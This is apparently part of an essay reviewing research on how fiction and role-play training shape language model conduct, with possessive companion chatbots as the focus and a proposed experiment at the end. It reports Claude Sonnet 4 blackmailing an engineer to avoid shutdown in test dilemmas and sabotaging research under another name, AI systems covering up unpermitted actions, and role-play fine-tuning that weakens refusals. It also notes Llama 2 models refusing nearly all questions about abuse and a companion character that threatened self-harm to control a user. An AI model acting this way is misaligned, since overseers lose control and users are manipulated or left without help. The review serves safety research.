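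InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in the prompt, including instructions to be polite. A companion app's persona prompt is also an instruction, so if a company had tuned its model this way and then described Mira as possessive, the tuning might well have made her more possessive than GPT-3 would have. Early safety tuning would have helped most with characters already described as kind.

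Later models did much better. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that newer GPT models, given mild openings from the same collection, produced a toxic continuation at least once in 25 tries for only about 1 per cent of openings, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-3. The prompts now included a description of the task, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the difference is so large. By 2023 a company with enough money and staff could suppress ordinary abusive language very effectively, though such language is fairly easy to suppress compared with a reproach like Mira's.

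### Training on characters' dialogue

The closest experiment to a test of story data is in *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), for which Tang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B, a model slightly larger than GPT-J, on the dialogue of fictional characters. From a collection of 95 characters, they picked 21 villains whose lines could be biased or harmful. They then made six versions of the training set, in which villains supplied between 0 and 50 per cent of the dialogue.

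As the share of villains rose, the model's scores on questions about offensive language and social bias fell steadily. The model also got better at playing characters, showing more knowledge of them and imitating their style more closely. A developer who wants convincing role-play therefore has a reason to include villains, but doing so may make the model less safe.

The fiction explanation predicts this dose-response pattern, but the safety questions were multiple-choice and didn't measure conduct. A model that has become worse at identifying insults won't necessarily insult anyone. The villains were also chosen for their potential to cause harm. Jealous husbands from romantic novels might have a weaker effect, because many readers, and possibly models, find it harder to recognise their behaviour as wrong.

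Role-play training can also weaken a model's existing safety tuning. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned 95 copies, each to play one character from the same collection. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned copies refused 74.8 per cent on average.

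The loss of safety was greater for more villainous characters, but it could occur even with a friendly one. In an example with Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, the model used the character's playful tone to justify a harmful answer.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning data also weakened safety, so some of the drop could have followed from almost any further training. A comparison with copies fine-tuned on an equal amount of plain dialogue would have shown how much of it the characters caused. The difference between heroes and villains is better evidence that the content matters, because all 95 copies received role-play training.

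The size of the loss also depended on the model. In a second experiment with ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's average refusal rate from 95 to 73 per cent, but lowered that of Google's Gemma-2-9B only from 98 to 91. The team developed a training method that identifies the riskiest lines for each character and keeps the model close to its original answers on those lines. With this method, LLaMA refused 87 per cent of the requests and played its characters about as well as before.

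Training can also give a model a much broader character than the new text describes. According to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Evans and his team made relatively small changes to training data and got models with generally awful personalities. The models suggested stealing cargo from ships and invited Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party. If small changes can have effects this broad, a developer can't predict how a companion will behave just from the scenes in its training stories. A model trained on stories about possessive lovers might stay within that role, or it might become unpleasant in other ways too.

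Learning a novelist's voice is different from learning a character's conduct. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) includes a passage by GPT-4o after fine-tuning on books. The narrator tells "you" how your fiancée searched your phone and old emails and found that you had cheated on her with fifty women. The passage is lively and written in the second person, like AI Dungeon's stories. But the study was about literary quality, and a model that can write this scene on request may never accuse a user of cheating in an ordinary chat.

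### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Stories might teach models good conduct as well as bad, and Anthropic tested this with stories about artificial intelligence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The team concluded that Claude's safety tuning, mostly on chats, had not prepared it for these situations, so it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training. That probably included a good deal of science fiction in which AIs turn on people.

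To change those expectations, the researchers had a model write new stories in which an AI behaves well. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. A comparison model was trained only on the chats. The model trained on both misbehaved significantly less, although the stories weren't about blackmail or written to resemble the tests.

In a larger experiment, the team combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to a set of such documents reduced misbehaviour to between a third and three-quarters of its level with the documents alone.

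These results make it more plausible that fiction influences how a model acts as well as how it writes. It is unclear which feature of the stories caused the effect. The versions with added stories also had more training text, which Kutasov and colleagues found helped. Many of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The team thinks this mattered, but acknowledges that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

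Another of their experiments suggests that the reasons a character gives for an action may matter. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. With better examples, in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The narrator of a romantic novel may also give reasons, such as presenting a lover's jealousy as proof of devotion, and a model could learn that justification along with the behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this.

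Training to resist temptation made little difference outside the kind of scenario it covered. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice worked much better. With just 3 million tokens of these examples, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with far more text resembling those tests, and it did better on a broader check of its conduct.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than the result of a single experiment, but it deserves some weight because his team investigates real failures, including attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they weren't allowed to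 take.

Lindsey's view is compatible with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training worked only narrowly while others reached further, and they tested a limited set of dilemmas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and excessive agreement. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could use public benchmark scores to improve their methods, and a developer would need a similar benchmark for possessive replies before trying the same approach.

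### Persona prompts in tuned models

Kutasov and colleagues also found that giving a model a different name can weaken its safety tuning. In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the new name partly detached the model from the character Anthropic had trained. Companion apps routinely rename the model, and their users talk only to a character such as Mira or Eliza.

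Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, came closer to testing romantic personas. They told five chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to be the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, then presented abusive and controlling situations in which the user was controlling the model's character. In one, the user was upset because dinner wasn't ready.

The researchers asked what emotion the model associated with each situation. For abusive situations, the largest Llama 3 tended to answer with anger when it played a husband, and with hurt or fear when it played a girlfriend. In another test, they asked whether the behaviour was controlling, with the user suggesting an answer. On average, Llama 3 models with a persona were easier to sway than the same models without one, especially in male roles. The older Llama 2 models often refused to answer, and a persona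 usually made them refuse more. One Llama 2 model left almost 90 per cent of the questions about abuse unanswered.

A single sentence assigning a relationship can change a tuned model's answers, but not always for the worse. Grogan and colleagues didn't measure whether the husband persona tried to control the user. To do that, they would have needed to record how the model replied when the user mentioned a friend or a night out.

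Explicit instructions to behave badly have a stronger effect. When Zhao and colleagues added unsafe guidelines to the prompt of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, without any fine-tuning, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 91 to 63 per cent. Tang and colleagues found that the combination of character and question also matters. The Joker, for example, is most likely to say something dangerous when a user asks about bombs. For a possessive girlfriend, the equivalent would be a message about dinner with Anna. Both characters would look harmless in a safety check that only asked about homework and recipes.

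Fiction can reach a user through a persona even if the developer never fine-tuned the model on fiction. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One of them began a romance with a user-made character based on a mentally ill man in a book. She didn't know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention, and when she wanted to leave him, he talked about self-harm and suicide.

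The character's description may have called for the threats, or the model may have drawn on the book from its training data. A researcher could test this by keeping the description and removing the names that identify the book. If the threats continued, the description would be enough to explain them. The interview alone isn't enough to determine whether the description was sufficient, whether safety tuning had failed, or whether the model had any.

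### What applies to GPT-2 and GPT-J

The toxicity experiments apply most directly to the early products, because Gehman and colleagues tested the model families behind AI Dungeon and Replika. They used a much smaller GPT-2 than AI Dungeon did, but a medium-sized version gave similar results. They did not test GPT-J, but it was also trained on web pages and books, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

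The recent work on stories applies less directly. Claude Sonnet 4 is a far more capable model, and it learned about well-behaved AIs before its makers trained it further on chats. Lit-6B and AI Dungeon's GPT-2 had no comparable later training to establish a helpful assistant. But the early developers used at least as much text. Walton trained GPT-2 on about 16 million tokens of gamebook stories, slightly more than the 14 million that changed Claude's behaviour, and Hakurei's 2 gigabytes would come to roughly 500 million. That was certainly enough to have an effect, though this doesn't show what the effect was.

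The loss of refusals that Zhao and colleagues measured has no close equivalent in Chai's original chatbot, because GPT-J had never learned to refuse. It is more relevant to companies that now build companion chatbots by fine-tuning a model that another developer has already safety-tuned. The idea that a model falls back on pre-training in situations its safety tuning doesn't cover may apply in an extreme form to the early products, which had no safety tuning and so had only pre-training to fall back on in every conversation.

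### A direct test

A direct test would begin with one base model and several sets of training text of equal size. GPT-J would be a good choice because it is the ancestor of both lit-6B and Pygmalion 6B, and its original training text is on record. A simple comparison of novels with chat logs wouldn't be enough, though. The novels might contain more jealousy, in which case the experiment would reveal the effect of jealousy and not of fiction. Four sets would separate them:

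| | Jealous partners | No jealous partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiction** | Romantic stories with possessive lovers | Romantic stories without them |
| **Real dialogue** | Couples' messages with jealous quarrels | Couples' messages without them |

The researchers would match the sets for length, sexual content and the number of passages that address someone as "you". They would fine-tune a copy of GPT-J on each set and keep one copy unchanged. They would then apply safety tuning to a copy of each of these five models, making ten in all. The safety tuning should contain no examples about jealousy, so that the experiment tests whether general training in good behaviour carries over to jealousy. Repeating the experiment with the safety tuning first would show whether stories weaken it, as role-play did in LLaMA.

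All ten models would receive the same conversations. In one version Sam mentions having dinner with Anna, and in an otherwise identical version he mentions eating alone. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) uses this method to study advice about a partner who tracks a woman's phone, varying the partner's stated reason among other things. The basic prompt mentions only affection, and other versions add a single clause about another motive, such as jealousy. For a companion, the researchers could also vary the persona, from no description to "a little insecure" to "possessive". They should write the user's lines in advance, because users affect the outcome too. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Replika gave harmful replies 26.6 per cent of the time to simulated users with an eating disorder, compared with 11.6 per cent for those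 with depression.

People who don't know which model wrote a reply would then mark it as possessive or not. This is hard to judge. When raters checked a sample of 60 items for *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with manipulating someone, they agreed less about whether an answer was harmful than about other labels. A narrow definition would help. Raters could count a reply as possessive only if it objects to Sam seeing Anna, demands proof of his love, or threatens a consequence if he goes. They would need to judge every reply the model produced, before any reward model or filter chose among them.

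Suppose the models without safety tuning gave these invented results: 20 per cent possessive replies after jealous fiction, 12 per cent after jealous dialogue, 4 per cent after calm fiction and 3 per cent after calm dialogue. The two main effects would be:

effect of jealous content = ((20 − 4) + (12 − 3)) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points

effect of fiction = ((20 − 12) + (4 − 3)) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points

Jealous content would then matter more than whether the text was fiction. Jealousy would have a larger effect in fiction (16 points) than in dialogue (9 points), which would support the idea that models pick it up more readily from novels. If the gap between fiction and dialogue vanished, a developer could screen all training text for possessive behaviour rather than single out novels.

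The experiment would need only about 430 independent replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers should use many different conversations and repeat each fine-tuning run several times, since one unlucky run could otherwise look like an effect of the stories.
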